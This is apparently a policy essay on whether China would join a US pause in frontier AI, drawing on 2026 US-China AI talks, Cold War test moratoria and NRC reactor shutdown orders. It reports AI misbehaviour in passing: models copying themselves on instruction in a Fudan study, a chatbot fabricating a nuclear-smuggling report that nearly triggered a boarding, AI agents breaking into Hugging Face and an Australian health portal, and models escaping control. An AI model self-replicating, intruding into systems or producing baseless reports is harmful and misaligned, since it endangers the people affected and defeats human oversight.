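Su's point about sovereignty is better evidence for the premise because it doesn't depend on who proposes the pause. A government that sees AI as essential to its independence has a reason to continue even if its rival stops. China's latest Five-Year Plan also makes using AI a main development strategy, and local governments attract AI companies with funding and cheaper rent. But much of this effort is aimed at using AI in factories and offices, which could continue with existing models during a halt in frontier development.

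China's approach to buying chips suggests that it doesn't put speed above everything else. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chip they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. If he is right on both points, China is accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States. But Chinese developers may have needed fewer H200s because they could rent better chips abroad, and Bessent has an interest in showing that licensed sales help China little.

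### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials have warned about losing control of AI for years. The September 2024 first edition of China's AI safety framework lists the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

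At their White House summit in September, Xi Jinping proposed to Trump that their countries work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to China's account as reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the English version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

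Some leading Chinese researchers go further than their government. In March 2024 the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao signed a statement of "red lines" with Western and Chinese colleagues in Beijing. One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two open-weight models the software tools to act on a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%. Because the researchers asked for the copying, the trials are little evidence of whether the models would try it unprompted.

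Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume. The documents support him on the dangers but much less on the remedy, because "under human control" is so broad that a government can endorse it without giving anything up.

The two presidents' public statements are nearly the opposite of what the race argument would suggest. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Trump's warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. A sceptic can fairly reply that the country in second place gains from any rule that slows the leader, so Xi gives up nothing by saying this. Better evidence would be a real sacrifice, such as Beijing stopping one of its own frontier training runs on safety grounds.

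### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The current talks began on 20 September 2026 in New York, where Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' mechanism for trade talks.

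At those talks the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. By the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September, the leaders had agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

The two accounts of the deal are similar except in what they call the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

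Neither government has published a definition of an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu asking whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) says the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security, and that China insists on equal terms so that the United States can't set the threshold alone.

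The Huxiu article also describes a near miss that such a channel might help with. Last spring, a US military analyst used an AI chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report claiming that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN reported the episode on 18 September, citing four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the episode.

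The article suggests that the near miss prompted the agreement, but its only evidence is the dates. Neither government has linked the two events, and the Hugging Face break-in had already given both governments a reason to talk. Halting a frontier model would not have prevented this kind of accident, because the analysts' mistake was trusting an ordinary chatbot.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA, the US government broadcaster, that for the channel to work, both countries would first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two countries would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably hire technical staff to do it. He thinks one likely reason for notification is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. That would have covered the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government health data portal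 if the portal had been Chinese.

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

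The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added an understanding about weapons. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act alone in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Xinhua's report of Xi's remarks mentions human control of AI in general. The understanding may be genuine, but outsiders have only Bessent's description of it, and nobody has explained which operations count as major.

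Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* also reported this. He told Americans that he would accept reasonable regulation, but not if it destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough in these statements.

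The governments set the next meeting of the dialogue for 27 November, UDN reported. On 24 November, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the talks should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. This would affect halts much more directly than a hotline does, because if both governments required similar tests, each would have its own reason to stop a model that failed, whatever the other did.

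None of the published terms from September or the summit in Shenzhen commits either country to stop or slow a model. The incident channel is for telling the other side about accidents that have happened or are under way, so a state could use it faithfully while training models as fast as possible. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip controls off the agenda in September, so the talks also avoided what analysts say is Beijing's main complaint.

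American officials want the superintelligence dialogue with China to stay limited. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a grand bargain or an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

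The dialogue could still affect whether China would continue. If an accident convinced officials in both countries that a certain kind of model was dangerous, each country would have more reason to stop its own. The two governments might also use the channel to reassure each other that an attack by runaway agents was not deliberate, which would ease the security dilemma a little.

### The race argument as seen from Beijing

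A Chinese official could argue that China must keep developing AI because the United States will, and would have good evidence. In November, after returning from Shenzhen, Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

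A cautious planner in Beijing would assume that American development will continue. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic and the bills in Congress suggest otherwise, but the delays were short and the president opposes a slowdown.

American officials openly give China as their reason to continue. Bessent argues that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, so the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. His premise is wrong, since American models broke into Hugging Face. Better American models might still help defend against attacks by Chinese ones. That would be a reason to keep using the defensive tools, and perhaps to keep improving them, but it hardly justifies running a model that auditors have found dangerous.

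China's foreign ministry blames others for confrontation and vicious competition, but it does not say that China would stop if the United States did. Su describes Beijing's motives as sovereignty and catching up. Each country cites the other's conduct as one reason not to slow down, but fear is not the only motive, since both also want the economic gains.

Progress in the talks may depend on how close the race looks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on the National Security Council, argues that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any cooperation. The Huxiu article illustrates this belief by treating the 2.7% difference in Stanford's AI Index as a sign that the gap has basically closed, though that figure is a poor guide to the lead in months. Chan thinks confidence has the opposite effect in Washington, where Trump is more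 willing to talk because he believes America is well ahead. A larger American lead might therefore make the White House more relaxed about an agreement. It could also lead Beijing to see less point in holding out, or just as easily convince Beijing that any agreement would make its second place permanent.

Premise 2 probably holds if the United States alone halts for weeks or months, since China would have no obligation to respond and has several reasons to continue. There is much weaker support for the claim that China would refuse to stop under any terms. The Chinese government can halt its developers and describes some of the same dangers as Amodei, and no American government has offered it an equal pause.

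### Other countries that could continue

Trump has suggested that no other country is close to the United States and China in AI. If so, a third country could not take the lead during a short halt, although developers subject to the halt could move there to continue their work.

The Gulf states are the most likely candidates because they have cheap energy and plenty of money for data centres. A research institute in Abu Dhabi has trained its own open-weight models, called Falcon, and Saudi Arabia set up a national AI company, Humain, in 2025. But their largest projects rely on American chips, which need American export licences, and often on American partners. The US government could make those licences conditional on respecting a halt, but it has no such control over the chips China makes for itself. The French company Mistral also trains its own models, and the EU's power to withdraw a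 model doesn't cover training.

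## What happened when one side stopped first in arms control

The United States and the Soviet Union each gave up weapons or nuclear tests before the other had agreed to do the same, and opponents of an AI pause think the results support their position. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* concludes that "Unilateral disarmament does not work". Four episodes between 1958 and 1991 test that claim, and in two of them the rival followed within months.

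### The test moratorium of 1958

At the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. The three countries had exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and fear of the fallout had spread around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, describes the political pressure this put on Washington.

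The United States kept testing in the summer of 1958 while scientists from both sides met in Geneva to determine whether secret tests could be detected. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. On 22 August, the day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed through final tests in September and October before the moratorium began.

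Eisenhower gave up less than it might seem. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had told him that the United States should be ahead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of 1958, so a mutual halt would preserve that lead.

The Soviets proposed a test ban even though they were behind the United States. State Department analysts thought Moscow saw the ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb. If so, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was willing to stop because he worried more about the bomb spreading than about the American lead.

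The negotiators in Geneva never agreed on inspections. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets at first wanted a veto over each visit. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The data were misleading because US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for years.

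By the end of 1962 the two sides were fairly close on the number of inspections. President Kennedy would consider five or six a year, and Khrushchev two or three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered the Soviet Union was "in a relatively weak position". He resisted inspections partly to hide that weakness, but an American negotiator could easily have mistaken his resistance for a plan to cheat.

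The moratorium ended openly on 1 September 1961, when Khrushchev began a large series of tests during the Berlin crisis and under pressure from his own military. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, but it had not done so. According to a chronology hosted by the advocacy group ICAAD, the Soviet tests included two explosions in late October that analysts put at 30 and 50 megatons.

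The Americans were less ready. Kennedy's national security adviser did not ask for a standby testing plan until 8 August, according to the US State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September and the first took place within two weeks, but atmospheric tests did not begin until the spring of 1962. The Soviets had prepared before they resumed testing, so the United States fell several months behind in atmospheric tests. The Soviets gained an advantage in very large bombs, which probably had little military use.

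Both sides went almost three years without fallout from their own tests. A government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. If one side had stopped alone, it would have prevented part of that harm. Likewise, a state that halts a dangerous AI model alone would prevent part of the harm from models that escape their developers' control.

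In June 1963 Kennedy pledged that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests, the only kind that would have needed inspectors, and those tests became routine. France and China never signed, and both tested in the atmosphere afterward, China until 1980.

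### The Soviet test halt of 1985

Mikhail Gorbachev also stopped first in 1985. He halted Soviet underground tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. This time the United States kept testing, and the Reagan administration replied that it needed tests to keep its existing weapons in working order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Break With Secrecy, Let Foreigners View Main Nuclear Test Site* (1986).

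Gorbachev repeatedly extended the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. In March 1986 he promised not to test until the next American test, which came on 10 April. The Soviet news agency announced the next day that the halt was over, but he renewed it after the Chernobyl accident, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*. When he extended it again in August, he was mainly addressing Reagan's critics in the West, according to an American government analysis held by the Reagan Library (1986). A government that stops first can't assume its rival will see the gesture as sincere.

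He also offered to allow monitoring on Soviet soil, which the Soviets had refused for decades. His scientific adviser, Evgeny Velikhov, arranged for an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet test site. By July 1986 American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from it, despite strong opposition in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle. In *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) credit this openness with reviving support for a test ban in Congress. On 8 August the House of Representatives voted to suspend American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviets kept to their halt, but the provision never became law.

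By December, five senior Soviet officials wanted to end the halt. They wrote in a secret paper, translated in the Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the halt and that holding back any longer "might cause harm to our security". They proposed to resume only after the first American test of 1987, so that Washington would take the blame. They also wanted to keep the number of tests roughly the same as before the halt, to preserve the political credit it had earned.

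The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of the month. The American monitors switched off their equipment after being warned that a test was coming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. Their stations had helped show that the Soviets were not testing, but Moscow did not let them measure the tests that followed.

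The Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests best fits the race argument. The Soviets stopped testing for 19 months while the United States continued, and then they resumed. But their loss was modest. The officials who wanted to resume claimed only that further restraint might do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium* reported that by September 1987 the Soviets had carried out 16 tests since resuming, more than two a month. That same week, the two governments announced that they would open full negotiations on ending tests.

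It is harder to say whether the halt eventually worked. In 1992 Congress ordered American testing to end by October 1996 if other countries stopped, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Von Hippel and colleagues link the treaty to the seismologists' work in Kazakhstan, but several of them organised that project and have a natural interest in the connection. The Soviet Union had also collapsed by 1992, which removed the main reason for testing. The halt probably made a ban easier to pass once the rivalry was over, but it did not persuade Reagan to stop testing while the rivalry continued.

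### Nixon and biological weapons

In 1969 the United States renounced an entire class of weapon, biological weapons, without asking for anything in return. On 25 November, Nixon (1969) said in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* that the country would destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence.

Biological weapons had little military value for the United States. Their effects were hard to predict or control, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled the president saying in private that he would answer a germ attack with a nuclear one. The United States also had a good reason not to develop biological weapons further, since they are cheap compared with nuclear ones and American research would have made them easier for poorer countries to copy.

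The Soviet Union appeared to follow when it and the United States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. The treaty entered into force in 1975. Nixon had backed a British draft while promising to seek the "necessary safeguards", according to the text of his statement in Harvard's Meselson Archive. But the final treaty had no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

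Soviet leaders expanded their programme instead of closing it. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded soon after the treaty was signed. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992. By then several insiders had defected, and Western governments had learned much more about the programme from them than from satellites.

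Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. They assumed the Americans had simply hidden their programme better. Without inspections, the United States couldn't detect the Soviet violation, and the Soviets couldn't confirm that the United States had kept its word.

Critics of unilateral restraint are right to cite this case, since the Soviet Union cheated for about two decades. But stopping did not clearly leave the United States worse off. The Soviet weapons were dangerous, but an American stockpile would not have protected anyone from them, and the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. It mainly lost the chance to demand inspections in exchange for ending its programme. Moscow probably would not have accepted them, given its resistance to inspections of nuclear tests.

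### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced on television that the United States would scrap or withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range arms for use on a battlefield or at sea. He promised to destroy all the ground-launched ones, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the stockpile of nuclear gravity bombs by about two thirds. Mikhail Gorbachev largely matched him eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin repeated the pledge for Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed.

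Neither side had a treaty, a count of the other's weapons or a right to inspect them. In November 1991 the CIA estimated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* that the pledges would eliminate almost 75% of Soviet tactical nuclear warheads, but it doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out.

The two countries mostly kept their promises. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, credit the pledges with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved. They cite an unofficial estimate that the Soviet stock was almost 22,000 in 1991, and calculate that it fell to about 5,000 by the early 2000s. The United States finished carrying out its pledges in 2003, five years late, and Russia probably finished a few years after that.

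The informality of the pledges still caused problems. Both governments had promised to put some warheads in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean somewhere far from the bases that housed the missiles and aircraft, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by the responsible department of the defence ministry, including stores at naval bases. In 2004 Russia declared that the pledges no longer bound it, but in 2018 it said they remained fully relevant. Nobody outside the Russian government knows exactly how many weapons it destroyed or kept.

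Bush gave up little that his armed forces wanted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed going further and eliminating every tactical nuclear weapon at sea, but civilian officials in the Pentagon held them back. In return, Bush got weapons out of a country that was breaking up, where he feared they could fall into the wrong hands. Moscow shared that fear. Sokov and Potter describe an Azerbaijani opposition movement's attempt to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s, which the Soviet military stopped. Gorbachev therefore had good reason to remove his weapons even if Bush did not keep his promise.

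Two later presidents tried to repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed large cuts without a formal agreement, and Vladimir Putin agreed to the cuts but wanted a treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration to cut long-range warheads by about a third, and Moscow refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and conventional weapons. Without a shared fear like that of 1991, Moscow gave much less in return.

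### The dispute over the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Free Beacon article relies on a different case, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It responds to Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and has called for an AI version of the treaty. Under the treaty, which entered into force in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The article counts five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified and four more states that have acquired the bomb since. It concludes that a treaty did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading and will not stop AI.

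Defenders point out that nine nations have nuclear weapons today, fewer than people expected. In March 1963 Kennedy said that the United States might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations by the 1970s.

Neither count is strong evidence. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he made his forecast, so he had a reason to choose alarming numbers. The critics count four later states, but three of them (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined the treaty, and Israel probably had its first weapons before 1970. The fourth, North Korea, signed the treaty and then built a bomb, but it withdrew before testing one.

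The better objection is that the treaty gets credit for restraint that had other causes. According to the Free Beacon article, most American allies went without the bomb because they trusted the United States to defend them. That is convincing for Japan and South Korea, and it fits the growing interest in nuclear weapons in both countries. But a guarantee and a treaty can support each other. A government with an American guarantee still had to worry that its neighbours might be building a bomb, and the treaty's inspections gave it some reassurance that they weren't.

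The treaty is weak evidence for or against a halt on AI. None of the five nuclear powers stopped anything to get it, so it shows little about whether a rival would match a pause. It is more relevant to what happens after two leading states agree, when others might still catch up. On that question, the result is encouraging if a few more states with a dangerous capability are tolerable, but discouraging if one is enough for disaster, as it would be with a model that could take control from people or an open-weight model that anyone can download.

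### What decided whether the rival followed

Four episodes between the same two countries are a small sample, and famous cases may not be typical, but the four differ in useful ways.

| First to stop | Could the rival check? | Military value of what stopped | How quickly could the first side resume? | Support at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USSR, 1958 | yes for the atmosphere, disputed for small underground tests | high | months | military opposed | joined, then collapsed in 1961 |
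| USSR, 1985 | largely, with sensors near the test site from 1986 | fairly high | weeks | military opposed | rival refused |
| US, 1969 | no | low for the US | years, after destroying its stocks | broad | rival signed a treaty and cheated |
| US, 1991 | no | low | quickly for stored weapons, years for destroyed ones | military in favour | rival largely matched it |

Negotiators argued most about whether cheating could be detected, but that only partly explains these results. Both test halts ended when the Soviets openly resumed testing, not through secret cheating. The 1991 withdrawals went far better than the biological weapons convention, though they had no more verification.

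The two unverified cases differ mainly in what Moscow wanted. In 1991 it feared losing control of the weapons it was giving up, while in 1972 it still wanted biological weapons. So a state can manage without inspections when its rival has its own reasons to stop, but inspections matter a great deal when the rival would prefer to continue.

When monitors can't detect every violation, a suspected one could bring down an arms control arrangement even if it was too small to matter militarily or never happened. Monitors can now detect nuclear explosions above one kiloton with high probability, but not every smaller one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, cites a 2020 American finding that Russia had carried out experiments with a small nuclear yield. The Arms Control Association responds in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*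 that a senior American official testified in December 2015 that only North Korea had done this in this century, and that the accusation against Russia first appeared in 2019. In autumn 2025 Trump called for the United States to resume testing, partly because he believed other countries were testing secretly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) warned that this would end a de facto ban of more than 30 years.

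States can more easily give up a weapon or a test program that has little military value, but giving it up also achieves less. Bush and Nixon gave up weapons their forces could do without. The superpowers permanently stopped testing in the atmosphere when they could test underground instead, and they kept improving their bombs. Supporters of an AI pause want governments to stop developing something when its perceived value is at its highest. The closest precedent is the Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1985, which the United States refused to join.

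The ability to resume quickly protects a state that stops first. Gorbachev could pause testing for 19 months because his test sites were ready, whereas Kennedy had to improvise in 1961. After that, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, Glenn Seaborg, wrote in October 1961 to oppose another "uncontrolled moratorium", according to the US State Department's *October 1961*. But readiness also makes a rival nervous, since preparing to resume if the other side cheats looks the same as preparing to cheat. A state that destroys what it gives up, as Nixon did, shows its intentions more clearly but takes a bigger risk.

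Domestic support mattered as much as anything the rival did. Khrushchev and Gorbachev faced generals who wanted to resume testing, and the Pentagon pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy to do the same throughout the first moratorium. Kennedy won the Joint Chiefs' approval of the 1963 treaty by promising more underground tests and better monitoring, and the Senate then approved it by 80 votes to 19. In 1991 Bush could act by himself because he commanded the weapons and his generals agreed with him.

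### Where AI is different

Governments owned nearly everything they gave up in these episodes. Frontier AI mostly belongs to private companies, which can lobby, sue or move some of their work abroad. A president can't withdraw a company's model the way Bush withdrew artillery shells, at least not without legal powers like those Commerce used in June. Private ownership also makes it harder for the rival to judge who is responsible for a violation. If an American company secretly kept training during a halt, Beijing might reasonably suspect that Washington had allowed it. A civilian organisation can also hide a military programme, as Biopreparat did very effectively for the Soviet Union, and AI developers have a much more convincing civilian business than Biopreparat did.

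On the other hand, information leaks out of companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed embarrassing failures of their own models, and their staff change jobs often. A large training programme at an American company would probably be harder to hide than a Soviet germ laboratory. Chinese employees would face far greater risks if they spoke out, so this openness would reassure Beijing more than Washington.

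Nuclear tests also had no paying customers. Weapons laboratories lost work when testing stopped, but ordinary businesses lost nothing. Halting a popular AI model costs its developer revenue from the first day and disrupts the companies that have built products on it. These losses make domestic support harder to keep, especially in a long halt. They also make the halt more believable, because a government that accepts such large losses is unlikely to be acting just for publicity. American analysts could dismiss Gorbachev's test halt as propaganda partly because he gave up so little by stopping.

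Agreements to destroy stocks, like those of 1991, are poor precedents for AI because software can be copied. Once Russia had dismantled a warhead, it needed factories and nuclear material to replace it. A government that agreed to delete a model's weights could keep a copy on a few drives, and nobody could verify the deletion. Test bans are better precedents because they restrict an activity, and training a frontier model requires large data centres for months. Whether an outsider can tell what those data centres are doing is a separate technical problem.

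The trouble over "central storage" could also easily happen again with AI. If two governments promised to "pause frontier training", one might shut down its largest runs while the other kept improving existing models and called the work safety research. Each could believe that it was keeping the agreement and the other was not. They would need to settle the wording before either stopped.

The most serious difference is how quickly the side that stops would fall behind. During the 19 months of the Soviet halt, the nuclear balance hardly changed, because both countries already had tens of thousands of warheads that would work for decades. If the United States had a seven-month lead in frontier AI and stopped development for 19 months while China kept to its usual pace, it would finish a year behind. A government that hoped its rival would stop too could not wait as long as Gorbachev did. It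 would have to set a much earlier date for deciding whether to continue the halt, probably within three or four months.

Speed also makes the informal method of 1991 more attractive than a treaty. Negotiators spent more than three years in Geneva without agreeing on a comprehensive test ban, while Bush and Gorbachev exchanged their pledges in eight days. Sokov and Potter describe a choice between speed and durability. Russia disowned its pledges after 13 years. That is a weakness in a warhead agreement, but a matched AI pause of even one year would give safety researchers more time than any halt so far. To get one, Washington would need to find a danger that Beijing has its own reasons to remove, and the most likely candidate is a model that neither government can control.

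## What nuclear safety regulators could stop during the Cold War

Supporters of halt orders want safety officials to be able to stop valuable machinery because it is dangerous, even if a rival keeps its own running. American officials did this with nuclear reactors during the Cold War. They shut civil power reactors within days of confirming a fault, and in 1987 and 1988 they also shut the reactors that made material for nuclear weapons. In the arms control episodes, by contrast, national leaders decided what to stop, mostly for political or military reasons.

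### Five reactors and an arithmetic error

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the country's civil power reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, it can suspend a reactor's operation immediately and hear objections afterwards, through an "order to show cause". On 13 March 1979, Harold Denton, who ran the commission's reactor office, issued these orders for five reactors in the eastern United States.

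Denton (1979) ordered the operator of Unit 1 at Surry, Virginia, to bring the reactor to cold shutdown within 48 hours. The operator had 20 days to answer or ask for a hearing, and any other interested person could also ask for one. Under the order, the suspension could be lifted once the operator had recalculated the stress that an earthquake would put on the safety pipes and repaired any part that failed the engineering code. Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic listed no such conditions.

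Stone and Webster, the engineering firm behind all five reactors, had used software that added earthquake loads incorrectly. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and vertically, and the software let a load in one direction cancel a load in the other. If one load was 10 and the other −8, the software gave a total of 2, while one accepted method, the square root of the sum of the squares, gives about 12.8. The pipes could therefore be much weaker than the designers believed.

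The NRC found the error because an inspector kept asking questions. In October 1978 the operator of Beaver Valley, a power station in Pennsylvania, reported what it thought was a mistake in a hand calculation, and in December it said it had corrected the mistake. The inspector wasn't satisfied, and NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* traces his calls and visits over the following months, up to a meeting on 8 March 1979 that revealed the engineers' method. Denton signed the orders five days later.

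No pipe had broken, and Denton told Congress that the chance of an earthquake stronger than the reactors were designed to withstand was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 a year at each site. But a single earthquake could have both broken the cooling system and disabled the emergency system meant to replace it.

Two weeks after the orders, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC let some reactors from the same manufacturer keep running while their operators made changes, although it judged that the risk at the five shut reactors had been "as high or higher". Its staff reasoned that a repeat of Three Mile Island would need several failures in a particular order. The rest of that manufacturer's reactors shut temporarily only after a further review. So a bad calculation led to a faster halt than an accident did. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would do the opposite,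 because a bad result in a structured test could not trigger an emergency order.

The table shows how long the orders lasted and what the operators paid for replacement electricity. The daily costs come from the NRC's answers to Senator Hart. Each total is the daily cost multiplied by the length of the halt, assuming that the reactors would otherwise have kept running.

| Reactor | Order ended in 1979 | Length | Cost per day | Approximate total |
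|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | 24 May | 72 days | $450,000 | $32 million |
| Beaver Valley 1 | mid-August | about 5 months | $160,000 | $25 million |
| FitzPatrick | 14 August | 154 days | $330,000 | $51 million |
| Surry 1 | 22 August | 162 days | $340,000 | $55 million |

The fifth reactor, Surry 2, was already down for repairs, so the NRC didn't estimate a cost for it.

Keeping the reactors shut cost roughly $160 million, but Kenneke (1979), in *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions*, told the commissioners that neither the operators nor the NRC's staff were comparing that cost with the risk of running them. This was partly because the consequences of a severe earthquake were so hard to predict. Skipping this comparison, which an economist might object to, made the orders much easier to issue. Denton only had to show that the pipes might not meet the standard, and didn't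 need anyone to agree on the odds of a disaster.

The halts also lasted well past the first estimates. In April, Kenneke estimated that all the reactors could be ready to restart by early June at best, but three stayed shut until August. He reported that the operators preferred redoing their calculations to strengthening the pipes, apparently because they feared that new hardware would require a hearing and prolong the shutdown. According to the NRC order lifting one reactor's suspension, engineers there reanalysed 96 pipe problems and only five needed new hardware.

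### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

In the second case, the NRC heard on 24 March 1987 that operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania power station, were sleeping in the control room. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, says investigators confirmed the reports before the commission acted. On 31 March it ordered Unit 3 shut down within 36 hours. Unit 2 was already off for refuelling and had to stay off.

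The NRC shut the station down because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Judging when a company has regained that kind of trust is much harder than judging when a pipe is strong enough. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's auditing office, found that the NRC had no criteria for what it or the company should do after such a shutdown. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order in April 1989, two years after imposing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

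The company also faced a record fine of $1.25 million. Replacement power for Maine Yankee cost more than that over three days at 1979 prices, so the lost output probably cost the company far more than the fine. Eight earlier violation notices and $485,000 in fines had not stopped operators from sleeping on the job.

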